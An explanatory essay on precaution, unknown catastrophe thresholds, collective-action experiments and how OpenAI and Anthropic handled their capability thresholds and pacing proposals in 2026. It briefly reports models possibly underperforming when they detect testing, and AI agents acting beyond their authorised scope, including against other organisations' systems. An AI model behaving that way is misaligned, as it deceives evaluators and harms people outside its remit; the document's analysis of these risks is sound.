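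Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin is 9.5% after 1,000 repetitions, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. A long enough series of these gambles will almost certainly end in ruin, even if each one looks reasonable. This holds only if the risk per gamble doesn't fall quickly. If the first carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2%. Whether AI development resembles the first series or the second depends on how much companies learn from each model about controlling the next.

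Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if building advanced AI and not building it both carry some risk of extinction, this argument counts equally against both. Each has infinite expected harm, whether its risk is 1% or 50%. Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but that record doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which some accelerationists hope AI would prevent.

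### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle lead "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who bans a new drug because of possible side effects leaves patients with the disease, so a rule against creating risks forbids the ban as well as the drug. He thinks people overlook this because they notice losses more than missed gains, fear vivid dangers more than familiar ones, and believe nature is kinder than it is. He accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money on prevention.

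Sunstein's objection is strongest against rules that cover every kind of harm. Taleb and colleagues reply that he ignores the difference between local harm and global ruin. Someone who crosses a road risks one life, and a mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. This distinction answers Sunstein's everyday examples, but not the case in which both options could end in ruin.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more general repair of the precautionary principle. According to *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he builds each version of the principle from three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. The parts must be proportionate, which for Steel means that a version can't recommend both taking and not taking the same precaution (consistency) and must prefer less costly precautions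 (efficiency).

A rule restricting any activity that has a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe would cover the training of frontier models. But a ban might push the work into secret military projects, which could also plausibly end in catastrophe, so the same rule would forbid the ban. To be consistent, the rule's supporters would have to demand stronger evidence of danger or choose a different precaution, such as inspections. Steel's reply therefore avoids paralysis, but people still have to agree on which routes to catastrophe are plausible.

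Another repair is to borrow a rule from decision theory, such as maximin or minimax regret. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option that, at worst, falls least short of what the best choice would have achieved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which these rules lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying, and adding an iron compound might save it but would harm animals that drink there.

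| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

"Better safe than sorry" is consistent with both doing nothing and adding the iron. Doing nothing is the better choice under maximin, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Under minimax regret, adding the iron is better, because its maximum regret is 5 units, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

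The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the threats are realistic, and the rejected options could have unacceptable results. People must also care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees. That last condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what faster progress could bring, and may not find the guaranteed minimum acceptable.

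The philosopher Max More proposed the opposite default in 2004. His proactionary principle treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must count the benefits a restriction would prevent, and the restriction must be proportionate to the danger. This is sensible when people can correct their mistakes, because they can learn from experience which technologies need rules. It is much less suitable for risks of ruin, because the evidence would arrive too late to use.

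The burden of proof matters most when nobody can prove either safety or danger, because it then decides the outcome. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends placing the burden on companies because this makes them research the risks of their products. That is a good argument for doing the same with AI, since the company that trains a model has the best access to it. But no test could prove that a model lies below a threshold whose position is unknown.

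### What a safe record shows

Suppose a threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100 on some scale, and every position is equally likely. Each step that doesn't cross it then raises the chance that the next step of the same size will. If developers reach 40 without crossing it, it must lie in the remaining 60 units, so the chance that it lies in the next 5 is 5/60, or 8.3%. If they reach 80 without crossing it, only 20 units remain, and the chance rises to 5/20, or 25%.

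Other assumptions give different answers. The table shows the risk of the next 5 units for four beliefs about the threshold.

| Belief about the threshold | At 0 | At 40 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100 | 5% | 8.3% | 25% |
| Exponential, with an average of 50 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Possibly very far away | 9.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| 50% chance that there is none, otherwise as in the first row | 2.5% | 3.1% | 4.2% |

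With an exponential belief about where the threshold lies, a safe record doesn't change the risk of the next step, just as a radioactive atom is no more likely to decay for having lasted a long time. In the third row, the chance that the threshold lies beyond a point x is 50/(50 + x), which is 50% for x = 50 and 9% for x = 500. A safe record then makes a distant threshold more plausible and the next step less risky.

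The last row shows that someone can become more confident that there is no threshold even as the next step becomes riskier. By the time developers reach 80, the chance that there is no threshold has risen from 50% to 83%, but the next step is more dangerous than the first one was because any threshold that does exist must now be close.

A safe record counts as evidence of safety when nobody knows how dangerous the steps are. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that the steps carry no risk or a 10% risk each. After 20 safe steps, the chance that the steps are dangerous has fallen from 50% to 11%, and the risk of the next one from 5% to about 1%. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they compare relying on a safe record to thinking that Russian roulette is safe because the last shot didn't kill anyone.

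A record of safe steps counts as evidence only if those steps could have gone wrong. GPT-2 was far too weak to seize power, so the fact that it didn't is almost no evidence about a system that could plan for months. A long record of harmless models is good evidence about similar models, but weaker evidence about one with a new ability.

Smaller steps help only if people learn something between them that would make them stop, or if they can retreat after a step goes wrong. Otherwise, under the first belief, going from 40 to 60 carries a one in three risk whether developers do it in one step or in four steps of 5.

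### When waiting pays

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of decision in 1974, using the development of a natural area as their example. They showed that when a step is irreversible and people expect to learn more about its consequences, waiting has a value of its own, because it keeps both options open. This is true even for someone who is not averse to risk.

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case it brings 10 units of benefit, and a 20% chance of causing 30 units of permanent harm. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose a year of research would reveal whether it is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 units on average, because nobody adopts the technology if the research shows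 it is harmful.

Waiting a year for research can be better than adopting now, even if the research might miss a real danger. If it has a chance d of revealing a real danger and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 1.2 + 6d units, which is better than adopting now when d is above about 13%. If the research has no chance of revealing a danger, the year is wasted and waiting is worth only 1.2 units.

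The answer also depends on whether people can reverse the decision to adopt. If they could abandon a harmful technology after a year, having lost only 3 units, adopting it now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4 units, slightly better than waiting. Waiting also loses its advantage when people can discover the harm only by using the technology. A small trial that they can stop is then better than either a full launch or a delay. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when laboratory research is informative and release is permanent, as with an open model whose parameters anyone can copy.

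Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, because people may die during the delay. The example includes this harm only as one lost unit of benefit, and a larger loss could reverse the result.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that spreads through many sectors while society learns about the risks. In their model, the best adoption path is gradual and usually convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. They also find that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

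Faster productivity growth can strengthen the case for delaying a technology. A technology that is useful for ten years and never improves provides 10% of its total benefit in the first year, but one whose productivity grows by 50% a year provides less than 1%. With faster growth, waiting a year therefore gives up a much smaller share of the benefit, and people could avoid more damage by learning more first.

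In this model, firms left to themselves adopt the technology inefficiently because they don't bear all of the damage they might cause. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the researchers favour combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Precaution can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

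The model is a good argument for caution about using AI in hospitals or power grids before anyone understands how it fails. It is less helpful if the threshold lies in the development of AI, because a laboratory could then cross it with an AI system that no hospital had ever used.

### Ten players and a hidden threshold

A single decision-maker who fears an unknown threshold can stop early, but several decision-makers have to trust each other to stop. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* presents a theory in which a known threshold solves much of this problem. Each country can see that its own failure to stop would bring on the catastrophe, so the threat of catastrophe enforces the agreement.

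Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the theory on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and another €20 that they couldn't spend. They could each buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold required, every member lost €15. The students announced non-binding pledges before deciding how many chips to buy.

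With a threshold of exactly 150, a group in which everyone buys 15 chips succeeds, and each member gets €32.50. If nobody buys any, each gets €16. Cooperation is worthwhile, but the students also have a reason to let others pay.

In other groups, the students knew only the range in which the threshold lay, and a computerised wheel chose its position after they had bought their chips. Suppose the range is W chips wide and the group is on course to reach its upper end. A student who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05, and raises the risk of catastrophe by 1/W. The expected loss to that student is €15/W. Buying the chip therefore pays if

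15/W > 0.95

which means that W has to be below 15.8. At a width of 20, the chip is still an excellent investment for the group, which gains €8 on average for every €1 spent. But the student who pays for it gets back only €0.80.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
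| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed sharply between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. In the second row, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the last row, only one group had any chance, and it was 7%. Earlier experiments found that uncertainty about the *size* of the loss did not affect cooperation, so cooperation depends on knowing where the threshold lies.

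Real rivals interact repeatedly, which softens the effect of threshold uncertainty on cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which 240 people received $40 each and played in groups of six. Over ten rounds, they could pay into a common fund, and they lost 90% of their remaining money if the fund ended below a threshold. When they knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups succeeded. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, groups paid in $101 on average and had a 42% chance of success. That is much better than the result for Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, but part of the difference arises because this range starts at zero, so even a modest fund may be enough.

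Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 didn't help. Narrowing it to $108–132 led groups to pay in significantly more and raised their average probability of success to 61%, though with only ten groups in each condition, the second increase could be due to chance. The result suggests that an early warning signal would have to be very precise to bring rivals together. Even the Atlantic forecast, based on 150 years of data, gave a range of several decades.

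### Rivals who doubt the threshold exists

The players in these experiments all knew that a threshold existed, but AI companies and governments don't even agree on that. Some of their leaders expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, while Jensen Huang describes talk of AI ending the world as science fiction.

Under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, if every student thought there was only a 50% chance that a threshold existed, the expected loss from withholding a chip would halve, and the dividing line would fall from 15.8 to 7.9. Cooperation should then fail even when the range is only 10 wide, from 145 to 155. With a possible threshold at exactly 150, a student who bought nothing would save €5.25 and risk losing €15, so cooperating would pay only for students who thought the threshold at least 35% likely to exist.

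Believers could make up for one or two sceptics in this game. Nine students can buy 180 chips and eight can buy 160, but seven can buy only 140, which is too few. In AI, careful developers may not be able to make up for a sceptic in this way. If the danger comes from the first system to cross a threshold, one determined sceptic can expose everyone to it, however careful the others are.

Larger stakes, on the other hand, favour cooperation. The dividing line is proportional to the loss, so if each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation should survive even when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. People who fear extinction have far more than that to lose. But a laboratory that breaks an agreement may also gain a lead worth billions, while a student who withholds a chip saves only a euro. There are also few frontier laboratories, and they watch each other closely,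 so the repeated game is a better comparison than the single round.

The experiments therefore don't predict that cooperation on AI will fail, but they do undermine the hope that fear of a threshold whose position is unknown will be enough to restrain rivals. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that studies disagree about whether it makes matters worse when players don't know the probabilities either. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

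Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries should penalize those that don't cooperate when the threshold is too uncertain to deter them. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, does this by restricting trade with countries that don't take part. In the game where the threshold lies between 100 and 200, an expensive chip returns only €0.20 on average to the student who buys it. A fine of more than €0.80 for each missing chip would make buying it worthwhile, and would work equally well on a student who didn't believe in the threshold.

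Such a fine needs a target that everyone can see, which can differ from the hidden threshold. The capability thresholds that AI companies have written into their policies could serve as targets if somebody enforced them. The difficulty is setting the target cautiously enough. Hurlstone's groups knew that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, so $22 from each player would have made them completely safe. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range, at $20 each, which left them with a 50% chance of catastrophe to save $2 each.

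## What did AI companies do when they reached their own thresholds?

A public threshold restrains a company only if reaching it has consequences. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached a capability threshold in their own safety policies. Neither stopped developing AI, though both slowed parts of their work that year, only partly because of the thresholds.

### Testing for danger

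To use a capability threshold, a company names a dangerous ability, decides in advance what it will do if a model has that ability, and tests its models for it. The company might guard the model more closely, limit who can use it, or halt development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's count of 12 published safety policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

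OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Under the 2025 version, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

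Testing whether a model has reached a threshold can be harder than defining the threshold. Anthropic tested how much its models helped people with protocols relevant to biological weapons, and set a twofold improvement in scores as a warning line. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, but Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and came without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

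A threshold based on computing power avoids these problems. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and one with 120 billion parameters and the same number of tokens needs 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over. The company can make this estimate before training starts.

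But those figures don't show that the larger model is dangerous and the smaller one safe. They leave out the computing power a finished model uses to think longer about an answer, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given ability. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but a poor substitute for testing them.

### Expected harm as a common unit

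Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues worry that a company with vaguer or weaker thresholds can move faster while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, who then feel pressure to copy it.

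For misuse, they propose translating every threshold into expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI raises attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $360 million, so AI has added $160 million.

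Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for open models, because users can remove the safeguards. The model in the example would add $16 million of harm with a factor of 0.1 and $320 million with a factor of 2. A company can therefore reduce the harm by restricting access, without making the model less capable.

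The method is only as good as its inputs. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their other inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons they propose no number, because there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to learn from. They identify the missing evidence, which is useful to anyone designing the next tests.

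### A test for faster progress

AI that speeds up AI research has no single victim or method of attack, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead of harm. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of that pace, plausibly caused in large part by AI. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 pace for "several months", and Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating".

The two numerical thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. Anthropic's is twice the normal pace for a year, which adds one extra year's worth of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal pace for "several months". That pace adds four extra years' worth per year, so it adds one if "several months" means three and two if it means six.

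Their proposed test has three steps:

1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. Calculate a baseline pace from a fixed period in the past. With a moving baseline, steady acceleration would keep raising the standard and might never register.
3. Compare a company's newest model with an earlier one. The company has crossed the threshold if it has improved at least five times as fast as the baseline over at least three months.

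On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. Anthropic had not crossed the proposed threshold, because the faster pace had lasted only four and a half months, which adds about 0.6 years' worth of extra progress.

Outsiders could repeat this test, which is an improvement on the companies' wording. But it is very permissive, because Anterola and colleagues chose a threshold that all three companies had in effect already accepted. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold pace at Anthropic is far below five. The test also measures only progress made before the newest model could contribute to research. And companies could influence the result by choosing when to release a model. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another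 67 days, the ratio would have been 1.8. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models by the end of their training, but outsiders often don't know when that was.

### OpenAI reaches Critical

On September 1, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, seven months after it first treated a model as High (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In August it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. It began releasing the model on September 3. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

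OpenAI reduced the chance that a very capable model would cause harm. That is reasonable if the refusals hold up and nobody steals the model. But even the highest level in OpenAI's policy did not keep the model off the market.

OpenAI's longest pauses came instead in response to incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits set for them, in some cases against other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

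These decisions depended on how the models behaved, which capability thresholds don't measure. An AI that often ignores its instructions can do more damage than a more capable one that follows them. A safety policy therefore needs a way to stop work after a model behaves badly, even if it hasn't crossed any capability threshold.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy, then meets its threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the previous version, if a model reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training it unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped that pledge partly because an executive thought it made no sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors raced ahead.

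As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic still promises certain protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, but it turned other promises into recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it now recommends that developers at certain thresholds give a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. This objection is strong. The executive's rivalry argument is familiar and may be correct, but competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the original pledge. A promise to stop is useful to outsiders mainly because it will hold when the company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to stop.

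*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. An earlier version warned that the company might "imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. On November 10, the company told investors that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

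The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. So by its own account, Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but based on a forecast. Ajeya Cotra had already reached the same conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

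Using a forecast is sensible, because by the time test scores show that research has sped up, much of that research is already finished. Zinner reports that Anthropic admitted to investors that it had once recognised an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't evaluate the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't named the future models it has in mind, and its forecasts for them are among the evidence it stopped METR from publishing.

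METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it doesn't mean that Anthropic's current models are catastrophically dangerous. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Crossing the threshold also doesn't commit Anthropic to a halt. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal by that point, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

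### The proposals for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to pace frontier AI development, which means deliberately limiting its speed without ending it. According to Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), he considered the 2023 call for a pause premature because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build AI, and because of the OpenAI incidents that summer.

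He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators that access.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, turns this into an outline for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and summarises its five parts:

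- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers could block a model's release or its training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that reach certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

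Amodei wants the legal waiting period to be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. It has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that no incident caused the delay, and that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models.

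Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

### What a waiting period would do

A waiting period gives the improvement cycle a minimum length. The table shows how many cycles would fit into a year if all progress stopped during the wait.

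| Length of a cycle without a wait | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait matters little while each generation takes months, but it matters a lot if AI shortens the cycle to weeks. If every cycle multiplied the gains by 1.5, twelve cycles would multiply them about 130-fold and three cycles only about 3.4-fold. The table exaggerates the effect because people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the company would lose only the extra help from the new model.

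According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. But a control rod lowers the reproduction number, whereas a wait mainly lengthens each cycle, so a loop with a reproduction number above 1 would still grow, only more slowly. The comparison fits better if the company keeps to its schedule despite the wait. On a 120-day schedule, a 90-day wait would leave the new model 30 days to help build the next one, which would weaken the loop.

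The right length also depends on how much people can learn in that time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. It covered the whole company rather than one model, but it suggests that 14 days is too short for a thorough outside review and that 60 to 90 days might be enough.

### Too weak, self-serving or harmful?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise "lame". He assumes that after recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a decisive level of ability, in which case the rule would add at most 12 weeks. He thinks companies need to stop, because nobody knows where the danger begins. His arithmetic is a good criticism of the 14 days, but a much weaker one of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, which would add a year or more over six generations.

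Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the strategy behind the proposal. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy the safety practices of a successful, careful one. But Anthropic has to be near the front to have the most influence, and Amodei admits that this speeds up everybody else. Whether the strategy reduces the danger depends on the quality of the practices that rivals copy, and Mowshowitz considers even the best of them badly inadequate.

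Other critics see the delay as advertising. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, but the delay made headlines on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

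This doesn't show that the delay was fake. Tech Trenches itself thinks something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic also used the time to move technical staff from improving models to safety and security, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although that number doesn't show how serious they were. However, the company has a strong interest in going fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its October filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. But Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involved. The two positions are consistent only if people keep a real role in the process, which an outside evaluator would need to check.

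A third group thinks the proposed law would do harm. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks Amodei has considered how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Limiting the law to frontier companies would protect small firms at first, but a newcomer would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. His concern about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator that can block training needs both secret information and wide discretion. Courts and published reasons could limit that power, but they would slow decisions.

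### How far one company can go

In 2026, AI companies delayed training, restricted a model's abilities and shelved a release, although each step put revenue or a competitive lead at risk. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible.

The delays were short, though. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's training delay is at least six weeks. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its former pace, it would make about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 12. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap also means that no single company can delay for much longer without falling behind. Not all rivals stopped at the same time. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

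A law could make longer delays possible by binding the main American competitors at once, but it would not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind. It would also have to define safety work, since both 14-day and 90-day rules would exempt it. Safety research can make AI more capable, so a company that decided for itself which projects counted as safety work could continue much of its normal research during the delay. Evaluators would have to see which model the staff were using, what they were using it for, and where the results went.

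## How do metaphors of progress affect the debate?

Dario Amodei compares a waiting period for new AI models to a control rod in a reactor, and he hopes companies will join a "Race to the Top" in safety. An operator can stop the reaction by inserting a control rod, but a runner who stops loses the race. Many people who follow the debate rely on metaphors like these to understand it, because few will ever work through a growth equation.

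The table lists the main metaphors, with a real use of each. The other columns give the conclusions someone would draw by taking the metaphor literally, which the people quoted may not have intended. For example, Eisikovits (2024) mentions the genie in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* to describe a view he considers misleading.

| Image | A real use | Direction | Who is in control? | Can people go back? | How sudden is the change? |
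|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | "the superintelligence race" (Transformer) | Towards a finish line | Each runner, over their own speed | Only by losing | Steady, until somebody wins |
| Brake and accelerator | "speed limit" (The Straits Times) | Along a road | One driver | Yes | As sudden as the driver likes |
| Genie | "some genies don't go back in their bottles" (Eisikovits) | Out of the bottle | Nobody, after the release | No | Instant |
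| Urn | "We can invent but we cannot un-invent" (Bostrom) | Unknown until the ball is out | People choose whether to draw, and chance does the rest | No | One draw |
| Precipice | "a crumbling ledge on the brink of a precipice" (Ord) | Along the ledge to safety | The walkers | Not after a fall | Instant |
| Takeoff | "take off" (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Upwards | A pilot | Until the plane is too fast to stop | A long run-up, then quick |
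| Explosion | "intelligence explosion" (Good) | Outwards | Nobody, after it starts | No | A fraction of a second |
| Tipping point | "on tipping course" (van Westen and colleagues) | Into another state | People, until the threshold | Only with difficulty | Slow, then abrupt |

The metaphors differ most on whether anyone can control the technology. Before offering any evidence, people who call for a brake on AI have assumed that somebody can slow it, while those who say the genie is out of the bottle have assumed that nobody can.

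### Which images fit a model?

A chain reaction is a good metaphor for recursive self-improvement with a reproduction number above 1. "Explosion" also implies that the growth is extremely fast and that nobody can stop it. Fermi's pile was a chain reaction, but it grew slowly and he could stop it. Anyone who calls self-improvement an "explosion" would also have to show that the cycles are very short, and training a new model still takes months.

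"Singularity" strictly means infinite growth, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that people now use the word for any rapid takeoff. They also suggest that AI reaching human level may bring a series of transformative changes instead of a single leap. If so, "takeoff" and "precipice" could mislead a government into preparing for one decisive moment and relaxing after it.

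The industry's own metaphors conflict. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and Sam Altman of OpenAI on already being in it. It ends with the claim that AI's builders increasingly believe they have passed the singularity's event horizon. These images have different implications for whether retreat is possible, because a walker can turn back in the foothills but nothing returns from beyond an event horizon. Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", a smooth curve that has no threshold and is easier to check against data.

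Ord's image of a ledge fits the accelerationists' model of time spent in danger surprisingly well. The ledge may crumble while people stand on it, which is a reason to hurry, but people who hurry are more likely to slip. The case for speed depends on which danger is greater, and the image doesn't show this.

Bostrom's urn represents choice less accurately. A ball's colour is fixed before anyone draws it, but how dangerous a technology is depends partly on which defences exist when it arrives. Unlike someone drawing from an urn, researchers can also choose what to work on. The metaphor of a brake and accelerator leaves out steering too, which is the focus of Buterin's programme. It also implies a single driver, whereas the main difficulty in slowing AI is that several companies and countries each set their own pace.

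### What race language adds

Calling the competition between AI companies a race implies a finish line and a single winner, but nobody has shown that AI has either. Suppose two companies compete for profits worth 100, and extra safety work would cut one company's chance of finishing first from 60% to 40%. If the winner takes everything, the safety work loses that company 20 units on average. If the winner gets 60 and the runner-up 40, it loses only 4. The race metaphor can therefore make caution look five times as expensive as it is. The metaphor would fit much better if the first company to reach self-sustaining acceleration gained a lead that nobody could close, but that claim is disputed.

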